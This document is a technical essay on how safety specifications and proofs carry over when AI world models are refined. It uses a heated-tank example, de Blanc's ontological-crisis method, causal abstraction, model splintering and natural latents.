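A proof that a system never reaches a bad state carries over from the coarse model to the detailed one. If the detailed model could get from a starting state to a too-hot state in ten steps, the coarse model could match each step, beginning at the starting state's partner and ending at a partner of the too-hot state. Partners share their labels, so that state would be too hot too. But the verifier has already proved that the coarse model never reaches such a state, so the detailed model can't either.

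Dalrymple and colleagues' level 4 world models have to be *sound abstractions* of physics, which is a version of the same idea with probabilities. Let f be the dynamics of the fine model, g the dynamics of the coarse model, and a the relation that sends each fine state to the coarse states that can stand for it. The condition in their footnote is, in slightly simplified notation,

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

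where the semicolon means "and then". On the left, the fine model takes a step, and then someone translates the result into coarse terms. On the right, the translation comes first and the coarse model takes the step. The condition is that the right-hand side allows for everything that can happen on the left.

This condition concerns how states change and places no requirement on bad states. The tank shows why that matters. Suppose the controller averages two thermometers, one in each layer, and we map each two-layer state to that mean. The heater raises the mean by at most 2 degrees in a minute, and the mean doesn't rise when the heater is off. The mean therefore behaves as T did, which makes the one-temperature model a sound abstraction of the two-layer model. The proof carries over, so the mean never exceeds 80.

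Suppose the upper layer starts at 80 °C and the lower at 60 °C, the heating element is in the upper half, and nobody draws any water. Heat that would warm the whole tank by 2 degrees a minute instead warms the upper half by 4. The mean starts at 70 °C, so the heater runs. It stays on as the mean rises to 72 and then 74, and switches off after three minutes, when the mean reaches 76. By then the upper layer is at 92 °C, which is 12 degrees over the limit, even though the proof about the mean is still correct.

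Katoen's second condition allows a map to merge two detailed states only if they have the same labels. The mean merges (76, 76) with (92, 60) because both average 76. If "too hot" means that some of the water is above 80 °C, only (92, 60) should have that label, so the condition rules out the mean. The maximum is acceptable because it exceeds 80 °C exactly when some of the water does.

When the map takes the maximum temperature, the dynamics need checking again. The hottest layer can gain 4 degrees in a minute, so a model that allows only 2 is not a sound abstraction. Changing the constant to 4 makes it sound, provided that the controller now reads a thermometer in the hotter layer. The induction still works, because from a reading of 75 the water gets no hotter than 79, and with the heater off, mixing can't make the hottest water any hotter. The layered tank can therefore be proved safe,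 but the proof requires deciding what the rule means, using a different sensor and changing the constant. A heater that warms the whole tank by 3 degrees a minute would have passed the old check but would fail this one, because it can warm half of the tank by 6.

Grumberg's engineers have the full program from the start and derive the coarse model from its text in a way that guarantees simulation. When people revise a world model, however, the coarse model comes first. Nobody can check whether it is a sound abstraction of the finer model until the finer model exists, so the theorem gives no assurance in advance. It can still save work afterwards, because checking the simulation relation means looking at single steps, while the property concerns histories of any length.

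A failed proof doesn't carry over to a finer model the way a successful one does, because the failure may come from behavior that only the coarse model allows. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* describes an automatic method for refining the coarse model just enough to remove such a false alarm. In the tank with the 3-degree heater, the alarm comes from assuming that all of the heat may stay in the upper layer. If a finer model of the water's circulation showed that at most 80 percent of it stays there, the rise would be 4.8 degrees, the water would get no hotter than 79.8 degrees, and the proof would succeed.

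The kind of property also matters. If a statement about all possible histories, such as "the water never gets too hot", is true in the coarse model, it is also true in the finer one. Statements that some history exists carry over only from the finer model to the coarse one. Many useful requirements combine the two, such as Grumberg's example that a system can get back to a reset state whatever has happened so far.

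For the tank, a requirement of this kind might be that the water can always get back to 60 °C. The coarse model satisfies it, because the temperature may rise in every minute with the heater on. Suppose a refinement adds that the heating element can burn out, after which the water never warms up again. The coarse model set only an upper limit on the rise in each minute, so it already allowed for minutes with no rise. It therefore still simulates the finer model, and the 80 °C limit carries over to the finer model, but the guarantee of recovery doesn't. To preserve every kind of statement that Grumberg considers, the matching has to work in both directions, which is called *bisimulation*. A coarse model that leaves out anything important will rarely meet that standard.

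### Ranges of probability

Many guarantees limit a risk instead of ruling it out. Suppose the heater's switch can stick, and the coarse model puts the chance that the tank overheats in a year between 0.01 and 0.05. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) uses ranges like this for every transition between coarse states. The analysis calculates the lowest and highest probability that the specification holds when an adversary may pick any value within each range.

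If a better model gives a risk of 0.03, the value is within the range the proof covers, and the guarantee of "at most 0.05" still holds. If it gives 0.08, the guarantee is false. The error is then in the range assumed for this tank, not in the verification.

A refinement can produce both results at once. Suppose a quarter of the switches come from a factory whose switches stick more often. Tanks with those switches overheat with probability 0.08, and the others with probability 0.02. The average is 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.035, well within the range. The guarantee therefore holds for a tank picked at random but, as with the layered tank, the acceptable average hides a part that fails, here the tanks with switches from that factory. For the guarantee to hold for each refined state, the range has to contain each state's probability.

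A coarse model with wide enough intervals errs on the side of caution. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) shows that the coarse model's maximum probability is never below the true maximum, and its minimum is never above the true minimum. The coarse and true values differ partly because the adversary in the coarse model can choose the exact value within an interval, while in the real system that value is random. As a result, some acceptable systems fail the check. A tank with a true risk of 0.03 would fail a limit of 0.04 if the coarse model could only establish that the risk is at most 0.05.

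Small errors also add up over time. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) tracks how the error an abstraction makes in one step spreads through later steps. In a related case, where the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tank's controller makes 525,600 decisions in a year, so if ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 0.59. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overheated tank, but the guarantee is much weaker than the certainty of the original proof.

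### Conditions that compare several histories

The 80 °C limit applies to each history of the tank separately, so an inspector with a complete temperature record of one tank could tell whether that tank broke the rule. Some requirements can't be judged this way because they involve comparing executions. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) lists requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness as examples. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow such requirements as safety specifications.

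Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out the general theory. They call one complete history of a system a *trace* and describe the system by the set C of all its traces. An ordinary property P is also a set of traces, those that are acceptable, and the system satisfies it if every one of its traces is acceptable:

C ⊆ P.

A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of traces. It lists the acceptable systems as wholes, and the system satisfies it if

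C ∈ H.

Let A be the traces of a coarse model and C the traces of a finer one, with all states translated into common terms. If the coarse model allows everything the finer one allows, then C ⊆ A. If the coarse model also satisfies an ordinary property P, then A ⊆ P, so C ⊆ P and the finer model satisfies P too. This inference doesn't carry over to hyperproperties, because A can be on the list of acceptable systems when its subset C is not.

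Suppose the tank's controller sends the power company one signal a day, either 0 or 1, and the specification is that the signal must not reveal whether anyone is at home. The coarse model allows either signal in either situation. Writing 1 for "at home", the possible pairs of situation and signal are

(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

In the coarse model, anyone who sees the signal learns nothing from it, so the specification holds. A finer model includes how the controller computes the signal from hot-water use, and only two of the pairs remain, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The signal now equals the secret. This is a valid refinement because the coarse model allowed both pairs. It preserves the 80 °C limit but not the household's privacy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, which a programmer refines into one that always outputs the secret.

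A finer model can break not only secrecy but also a limit on an average over all executions, which Clarkson and Schneider mention too. If the coarse model has waits for hot water of 10 and 50 seconds, equally likely, the average is 30 seconds and meets a limit of 40. If only the 50-second waits occur in the finer model, the average rises to 50 and exceeds that limit. A limit of 60 seconds on every single wait would still hold.

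Computer scientists knew about this problem decades before guaranteed-safe AI. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) wrote that refinement was already known not to preserve security. The problem became known as the *refinement paradox* because each step in refining a program is supposed to keep what the earlier steps established. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* reports that the paradox troubled many early definitions of secrecy. It also quotes the computer scientist Bill Roscoe, who thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave insecurely. On Roscoe's view, the coarse system was never secure.

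Some researchers instead restricted which refinements are allowed. Mantel (2001) proposed refinement operators that preserve the flow of information along with other properties. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, added a variable that tracks which values of the secret an adversary still considers possible. If the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and a program reveals whether it is odd, the set of possible values shrinks from four to two. A development step counts as a refinement only if it leaves the adversary knowing no more than before.

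These remedies suit a programmer, who can reject a bad refinement and write the program differently. People who discover how a tank's controller or its household really behaves have to correct the model to match, even if that means including the fact that the signal equals the secret. Roscoe's remark is more useful here, because it directs attention to the specification. The coarse model allowed a signal of 0 or 1 in either situation because the modelers didn't know how the signal arises, but the verifier treated this as if the power company didn't know either. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend allowing several behaviors when a model includes people or other very complex systems, so models of the kind they have in mind would often be prone to this confusion.

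Clarkson and Schneider proved that the hyperproperties immune to the removal of histories are the *subset-closed* ones, where every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. This class includes all ordinary properties, restated as hyperproperties, and all hyperproperties that a finite number of partial histories can refute. One example, which concerns secrecy, is *observational determinism*. It requires that any two histories that look the same to an outsider at the start look the same throughout. Only a pair of differing histories can violate it, and removing histories never creates such a pair.

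The coarse model of the tank's signal would have failed this stricter test because it allowed both 0 and 1 from the same starting point. The owner would have had to redesign the controller before getting any certificate, perhaps by making it send its signal on a fixed schedule. The test also rejects some harmless systems, such as one that picks its signal by tossing a coin.

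## Can a specification be translated automatically into a new model?

Someone has to choose a map between two models' states before a proof can carry over from one to the other, and for the heated tank that choice determined what the safety rule meant. In his 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc tried to automate the choice. Programmers would write a utility function once, for a model they understand, and a program would translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. The program could do this before the agent was turned on.

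### Matching two models by their structure

De Blanc's method applies to *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the new state. A revision may change the states, but the possible actions and readings stay the same.

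A few matrices describe a model like this completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with a column for each current state and a row for each next state. The output matrix A has a column for each state and a row for each reading. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

The program looks for a *stochastic map* from new states to old ones, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. De Blanc calls it φ, the letter that Dalrymple and colleagues use for a specification. Once the program has the map, translating the utility function U is easy. The new utility of a state s is the average utility of the old states it maps to:

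(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over all old states r.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical, φ should come close to that pairing.

To make this something a program can search for, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be an exact inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from an old state, and the sensor readings should agree as well. In symbols, with each product read from right to left,

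φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x,

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

This is an approximate version of bisimulation. De Blanc measures how good the approximation is by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which for a distribution P and an approximation Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)).

It is zero if the two are the same. If P is certain of an outcome, the divergence is about 0.7 when Q gives that outcome a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when Q gives it one in a hundred. It is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc uses each model's own matrices as P and the translated ones as Q, and adds up the divergences of all the columns. The program then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ with the smallest total. (The formula printed in the paper also applies φ⁻¹ to sensor readings, which are not states, but the prose beside it doesn't make this slip.)

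### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes its corridor is four squares long. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

The program searched by *hill climbing*. It started from random numbers and kept making small changes that reduced the total divergence until no small change helped. A search like this can stop at a local optimum, a solution that beats everything close to it but may not be the best overall. The program found several of these, and de Blanc reports the best result after ten runs:

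| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal translates directly to the longer corridor. The utilities of the four old squares were 0, 0, 0, 1 and those of the five new squares are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent should walk to the right end, and most people would say the same. De Blanc mentions one alternative, stopping a step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected, but considers it a stretch.

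The new middle square is split almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3 because it behaves like old square 2 for steps right and like old square 3 for steps left. A step right from the middle should lead to new square 4, which the old model predicts only from old square 2. A step left should lead to new square 2, which the old model predicts only from old square 3. If φ sends the middle square to old square 2 with probability p and to old square 3 with probability 1 − p, the divergences for these two steps contain −log p and −log(1 − p), and their sum is smallest when p is one half.

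De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is fair when the translation starts in the old model, where squares 2 and 3 return to themselves with probability about 0.85. But it overstates the recovery for the new model's middle square, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbors.

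### A prohibition in the same corridor

De Blanc tested a goal rather than a safety rule. Suppose the rule is "never stand on the second square". If a violation counts as 1 and no violation as 0, the four old squares have the values 0, 1, 0, 0. The same φ translates these into 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0.

The 0.503 is a measure of doubt about whether the rule covers the middle square. A verifier that bounds the probability of a violation cannot represent this doubt separately, and would incorrectly treat the number as a 50.3 percent chance of harm. If the agent stands on the middle square ten times, with an independent 50.3 percent chance of harm each time, the probability of at least one harm is 99.9 percent. But if the doubt is about the rule's meaning, either all ten visits break the rule or none do.

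In another example, one plan has the agent stand on the middle square, and a second has it toss a coin and go to either square 2, which is forbidden, or square 4, which is allowed. The plans score 0.503 and 0.5, so a verifier would rate them almost equally. But asking the author of the rule one question could settle whether the first plan is allowed, while the second would be unsafe whatever the author answered.

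Even the values of 0 and 1 depend on what the rule's writer meant. The old second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. If the rule was meant for the square one step from the left end, it now forbids square 2. If it was meant for something two steps from the right end, such as a doorway that has to stay clear, it now forbids the middle square and allows square 2. (De Blanc's unlikely alternative for the goal comes from the same ambiguity, since the old right end was also three steps from the left end.) The program doesn't account for the second reading and marks square 2 as a certain violation.

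A cautious designer could forbid every square with a value above zero. In this example, that would cover both readings but forbid one extra square. However, hill climbing doesn't reliably produce exact zeros. The reverse map contains a few entries like 0.014 and 0.001 that match an old inner square with the new left end, so someone would have to decide which values are small enough to ignore.

### The objections of the first readers

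The corridor example partly supports the 2011 complaint that the philosophical questions should come before any algorithm. One small question of this kind is which description of "the second square" matters, and the program produces an answer without identifying the question. The algorithm was still useful, because the ambiguity is much easier to see in a column of numbers than in a general discussion of values.

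Another reader in the same LessWrong discussion found much of the method unmotivated and asked why de Blanc used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. D(P‖Q) generally differs from D(Q‖P), so the reader wondered whether an agent would behave erratically as it changed ontologies. This asymmetry is harmless because de Blanc's total compares the models in both directions, so swapping the two models, along with φ and φ⁻¹, leaves it unchanged. Within each comparison, one side is a model's own prediction and the other is an approximation of it, so there is no reason to treat them alike.

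The worry about erratic behavior is justified for a different reason, which is that translating a rule into a new model and back can change it. Suppose the agent translates the rule into the five-square model, finds that the corridor had four squares after all, and translates the rule back with φ⁻¹. The values 0, 1, 0, 0 return as about 0, 0.85, 0.14, 0, so the forbidden square is now slightly less forbidden and an allowed square is slightly forbidden. An agent can avoid this by keeping the original rule and translating from it every time.

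The 2013 objection that a translated utility function may be well defined but unwanted used the example of an agent on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. The agent wants to get as far along as possible, so the utility of a position is its number. It then discovers that each position consists of ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 along the line. If φ sends each small position to the large one that contains it, positions 90 to 99 all have utility 9, and the agent has no reason to move from 90 to 99. The critic wanted utility to rise smoothly instead, and proposed choosing among the possible utility functions by general preferences for smoothness, symmetry and simplicity.

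Someone later pointed out in a reply that de Blanc's map is stochastic and can therefore produce gradual slopes. It does so in the corridor: if the old utilities are 1, 2, 3, 4, the map from the ten runs gives 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, with no flat stretch. The same blending produced the 0.503. It helps with a goal that comes in degrees but causes trouble with a prohibition, and a program given only the structure of the models can't determine which of the two it is translating.

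The method also has practical limits, which de Blanc acknowledged. It doesn't cover continuous models or time steps of different lengths, and the computation grows quickly with the number of states. For an old model with 100 states and a new one with 10,000, φ has a million entries, and each of the new model's transition matrices has 100 million.

### When two maps fit equally well

Faster computers would not remove the ambiguity in the corridor. There are 1,024 ways to assign each of the five new squares to one of the four old ones. The sensor readings rule out all but eight, because the ends must go to the ends and the inner squares to the inner squares. If the assignment must also keep the squares in order and use both old inner squares, two assignments remain. They differ only in whether the middle square goes to old square 2 or old square 3.

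These two maps are mirror images. De Blanc's total stays the same when left and right are swapped throughout, so it gives both maps the same score, as would any other measure that ignores names. Structural matching recovers what shows up in the effects of actions and in sensor readings, such as the ends and the order of the squares. It doesn't recover the author's reason for the rule, which shows up in neither.

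A map between the old and new models can fit perfectly and still translate the specification wrongly. Imagine a robot in a hallway with two storerooms that look the same to its sensors. When it chooses "enter", a door opens onto one of them at random, and when it chooses "leave", it returns to the hallway. One storeroom belongs to a neighbor, and the robot must not take anything from it. If the new model has the same structure, one map pairs each storeroom with itself and another swaps them. Both maps have a total divergence of zero, but the second would allow the robot to take things from the neighbor's storeroom.

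The translation that best matches the dynamics is sometimes the wrong one. In the two-layer tank, a method that matches dynamics would tend to pick the mean temperature over the maximum, which would allow the top layer to get hot enough to scald someone.

Information from outside the two models can break a tie. If an agent discovered the fifth square because builders had knocked through the right-hand wall, it would have a good reason to number the squares from the left. De Blanc's program receives only the two models, with no information about how one replaced the other.

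### A stricter test for translations

Research on *causal abstraction* studies when a coarse causal model can safely replace a detailed one. In these models, a function determines each variable from other variables, and an *intervention* overrides that function, for instance by setting the variable to a chosen value. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) states the central condition that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

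No assignment of the five squares to the four passes this test. The left ends have to match, so new square 4, three steps to the right, has to match old square 4. But the right ends have to match too, so new square 4, one step to the left, has to match old square 3. The four-square model is therefore wrong about the corridor's length, not a coarse description of the five-square one, and a designer would want to know that before translating anything.

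A strict pass-or-fail test is often too demanding, so researchers also measure the size of the mismatch. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses the largest distance between the results of the two routes. It counts any map that reaches every coarse value as an abstraction and treats consistency as a separate requirement. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) likewise separates the rules for permissible maps from the test of whether reasoning in the two models agrees.

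A coarse model can also be reliable for some questions and not for others. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) makes this idea precise. The old corridor model correctly predicts that ten steps to the right will bring the agent to the right end from anywhere, but it is wrong about where three steps from the left end will bring it. This helps with a safety specification, because the coarse model has to be right only about the questions that matter to the specification. The paper also gives an algorithm that builds a coarse model consistent with the detailed one for every question the coarse model can express. The algorithm takes the map between the two models as an input, so somebody must already have chosen that map.

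The map's flexibility matters a great deal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines the common use of causal abstraction to check whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. It proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network if the maps are unrestricted. In experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. A flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself, so a good fit is no evidence that the network contains the algorithm. The paper suggests allowing only linear maps where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

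### Using people's judgments as well

The people who wrote a specification can often say how it applies to a new case. In Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the translation has to fit such judgments as well as the world. Their setting is a person who rates an AI system's behavior according to a few features. In their usage, an ontology λ lists how strongly each feature is present in a course of events ξ. The person's values are a list of weights R, one for each feature, and the value of ξ is the weighted sum

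G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R.

A second model has its own, usually richer, ontology λ̂. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ that converts the second model's features into the person's, so that Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ. Like de Blanc's φ, Ψ maps the new ontology to the old one. Its transpose converts the person's weights R into weights ΨᵀR on the second model's features. With these weights, the second model assigns every course of events the same value as the person does.

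People also make mistakes about what they see, so Lang and Forré require the translation to reproduce the person's beliefs accurately too. If it does, the second model can represent anything the person might value and any resulting ratings. If the ratings also leave no ambiguity within that model, one can infer the person's values without knowing exactly which features the person thinks in.

In one of their examples of ambiguity, an evaluator rates four blocks of code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so none of the ratings reflects an opinion about vulnerabilities, and the ratings are compatible with values that reward them. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity.

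Like the missed vulnerability, the middle square of the corridor is a case the old rule doesn't cover. The twenty numbers in φ could not settle how to judge that square, but one answer from the author would. In a large model, it is hard to know which cases to ask about.

Lang and Forré show what follows if a translation exists, but their proposal for building one out of large AI models is preliminary. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which linearly translate a language model's internal values into features that people can interpret. However, linear maps can't express every translation. For example, a linear map can compute the mean of two layers' temperatures but not the maximum, unless the new ontology already includes the maximum as a feature.

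### Noticing that a concept has split

If some translations need a human decision, it would help to detect which ones. Stuart Armstrong, whose 2011 typology rated the dangers of ontological crises, later worked on this under the name *model splintering*. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong uses the term for what happens when concepts that work in one world model break down in the next. *Value splintering* is the resulting damage to a goal.

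Armstrong's standard example is a machine that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. At first its model represents only color, and its reward is the number of red objects. A better model also represents shape. The reward could now be translated as the number of red objects, the number of cubes, or the average of the two, and these translations agree as long as every red object is a cube. The reward splinters once the model has to cover red eggs, because the translations then disagree.

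The definition considers only simple translations. Without that condition every reward would splinter, since "red objects except this one" also fits the past perfectly. But Armstrong has no exact definition of "simple", so anyone applying the method must still judge which translations qualify.

Two harmless revisions can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the machine first moves to a setting with red objects of many shapes while its model still represents only color, and the model then gains shape as a feature. At each step, the natural translation is to keep counting red objects. Neither step looks ambiguous, but comparing the first model directly with the last shows that the original reward could equally have been about cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends checking for splintering from the original training situation rather than from the latest translation, which also avoids the blurring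 in de Blanc's corridor.

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that a concept can sometimes be extended in one clear way and sometimes in several. When there are several, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests relying on people's preferences about how to extend their values, such as consistency, simplicity and analogy with other values. If several extensions still remain, the AI should adopt a conservative mix of them. For the rule in the corridor, that would mean staying off the middle square. This works for prohibitions as long as some useful action is allowed under every reading.

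### One language for all models

Comparing translations requires stating them exactly, which is hard when the two models come from different fields and exist only as separate programs. davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, proposed to solve this with a *meta-ontology*, a framework that would contain every ontology modelers need "and adapters between them". (davidad is the name under which David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, often writes.)

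They expect each class of system to need its own definitions and theorems, with formal translations between the classes. An engineer could then model part of a machine with smooth equations and translate that model into a more general class to connect it to a component that fails at random. They hope to build the framework from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. The framework would have to specify what a system is and what it means to compare or combine two systems.

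Parts of the theory for automatic translation exist. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) develops a general theory of systems, their interfaces and their interactions. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) bring earlier definitions of causal abstraction into one framework and prove that certain calculations about interventions in a coarse causal graph give valid results for the detailed graph, even when some common causes are unobserved.

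The work as a whole is unfinished. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* still listed a meta-ontology as an aim of the £59 million British research program of the same name, and compared this aim to the relational model of 1970, on which SQL databases are based. The research agency ARIA, which funds the program, lists 22 theory projects in its own *Safeguarded AI*, 15 of them still active. ARIA wants the projects to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages.

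A shared language would give every model an exact meaning that doesn't depend on the program that runs it. Davidad and Lynch contrast such models with ones that exist only as huge bodies of loosely specified code. A translation map would be a formal object, and a computer could check whether it respects the dynamics of both models, and for which questions it does so. People who disagreed about a translation could find the exact states on which they differ.

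The language would not determine which of the passing maps to use. Someone could use it to describe both corridors and the two mirror-image maps, and to prove that the two maps fit equally well. Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) describes a world model as a claim that a particular subject makes about what deserves attention. On that view, a new model may reflect a change in what its makers attend to, and they may not share the concerns of whoever wrote the old rule.

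Authors can put more of those concerns into the rule itself. "Two steps from the right end" and "one step from the left end" both translate unambiguously into the five-square corridor. The language could express either as easily as "the second square", but in a four-square corridor the author had no reason to think the wording mattered.

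## Are there concepts that keep their meaning in every good model?

Someone who knew in advance which concepts would survive a revision could write the specification using only those, and nobody would later have to choose between two readings of "the second square". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that such concepts are common. Under this *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most human concepts summarize the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and many kinds of mind arrive at approximately the same summaries. For example, a tank of water contains more molecules than anyone could track, but a person at the other end of the pipe needs only a few numbers, such as the temperature, to know whether the water will scald.

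The hypothesis matters for goals because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* puts it, what people want depends on variables in their own models of the world, not on the state of every particle. In principle, another model might contain nothing that corresponds to those variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the more general point that two models can make the same predictions but work quite differently inside. In practice, though, babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the things a word could mean.

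### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when the makers of one model can be sure that its concepts will translate into another. They consider two models of the same environment, here an old one and a new one. Both predict two observable things, X and Y, such as the detailed states of two halves of a tank. Each model also has a *latent*, a hidden variable that explains how X and Y are connected. The old model's latent is Λ₀ and the new one's is Λ₁.

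The theorem uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: both models give every pair of values the same probability, P₀(x, y) = P₁(x, y).
- *Mediation*: a latent accounts for the whole connection between X and Y. For anyone who knows its value λ, learning X reveals nothing more about Y, so P(x, y | λ) = P(x | λ) · P(y | λ).
- *Redundancy*: X alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is Y alone, so Λ₀ = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g.

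The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because the rolls are independent once you know the bias. The color of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph if any one patch reveals it. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Whether a variable qualifies depends on how you divide up the data. You can learn little about a die's bias from a single roll, but two batches of 500 rolls each give almost the same estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the batches.

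Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The proof is short in the exact case. Once the value of the new latent Λ₁ is fixed, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too. But both always equal Λ₀, so Λ₀ is independent of itself and cannot vary. Therefore Λ₀ = h(Λ₁) for some function h.

This h is a translation map from the new model to the old one, and the theorem allows no other. De Blanc's program had to search for the best-fitting map, whereas here anyone who has Λ₁ can use the new model to predict X and then apply f to the prediction to recover the old concept.

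The second theorem shows that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose the old latent Λ₀ mediates, and its makers want it to be a function of whatever mediating latent the new model uses. The new model could use X itself, since Y adds no information about X once X is known. X alone must then determine Λ₀. The new model could also use Y, so Y alone must determine Λ₀ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so Λ₀ is a natural latent. The assumption that Λ₀ mediates excludes trivial cases such as a constant, which translates into every model but carries no information.

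### How much error can a guarantee stand?

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* relates them to two older measures from information theory. For two variables X and Y, the first measure is the most information about a common variable that can be determined with certainty from X alone and also from Y alone. The second is the least information a variable must contain to explain the whole connection between X and Y. For most distributions these amounts differ, so no exact natural latent exists. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a follow-up from July 2026, points out that one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. For example, if two sensors each report "hot" or "not hot" and disagree once in a hundred readings, neither sensor's reading can be determined with certainty from the other's.

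The theorems therefore need to tolerate error, and they do. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of *entropy*, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches sometimes have different medians.

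Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first median averages 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up about 6 percent of the possibilities, and their median is nearly as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so they contribute roughly 0.06 bits. The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

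That translation is excellent for everyday communication but poor for a safety guarantee. The two medians differ in a little under 2 percent of such experiments, and a specification that allows only one failure in a million cases can't rely on a concept this uncertain. But the uncertainty is concentrated in borderline cases, so adding a margin removes most of it. If a rule requires a bias of at least 0.6 instead of a majority of heads, the chance that a batch of 1,000 flips has more tails than heads is below one in a billion.

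### The tank, mixed and layered

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring one moderately large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature of all of it very precisely, which gives redundancy. The molecules move chaotically, so chunks that aren't too close together are roughly independent given the temperature, which gives mediation. Temperature should therefore be an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

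The same reasoning applies to a well-mixed storage tank. Let X be the detailed state of the upper half and Y that of the lower half. The temperature T can be determined from either half, and it explains what the halves have in common. Any later model that makes the same predictions about both halves, and explains the connection between them, must contain something that determines T. The rule "T never exceeds 80 °C" then has a definite translation into the new model, whatever variables that model uses.

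Now suppose the water settles into layers, at 92 °C above and 60 °C below. Someone who measures only the lower half can no longer work out the temperature of the upper half. If eight lower temperatures are equally likely for each upper temperature, someone who measures only the upper half still lacks 3 bits of information about the mean. The maximum isn't redundant either, because it can't be determined from the lower half. Without redundancy, the guarantee no longer applies.

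Smaller chunks restore it, because the left and right sides of the upper layer still have the same temperature. The upper temperature U is therefore natural over those two sides, and the lower temperature L is natural over the two sides of the lower layer. An author who had written "no part of the water exceeds 80 °C", in a model with a temperature for each small region, would have used a concept that survived the discovery of layers.

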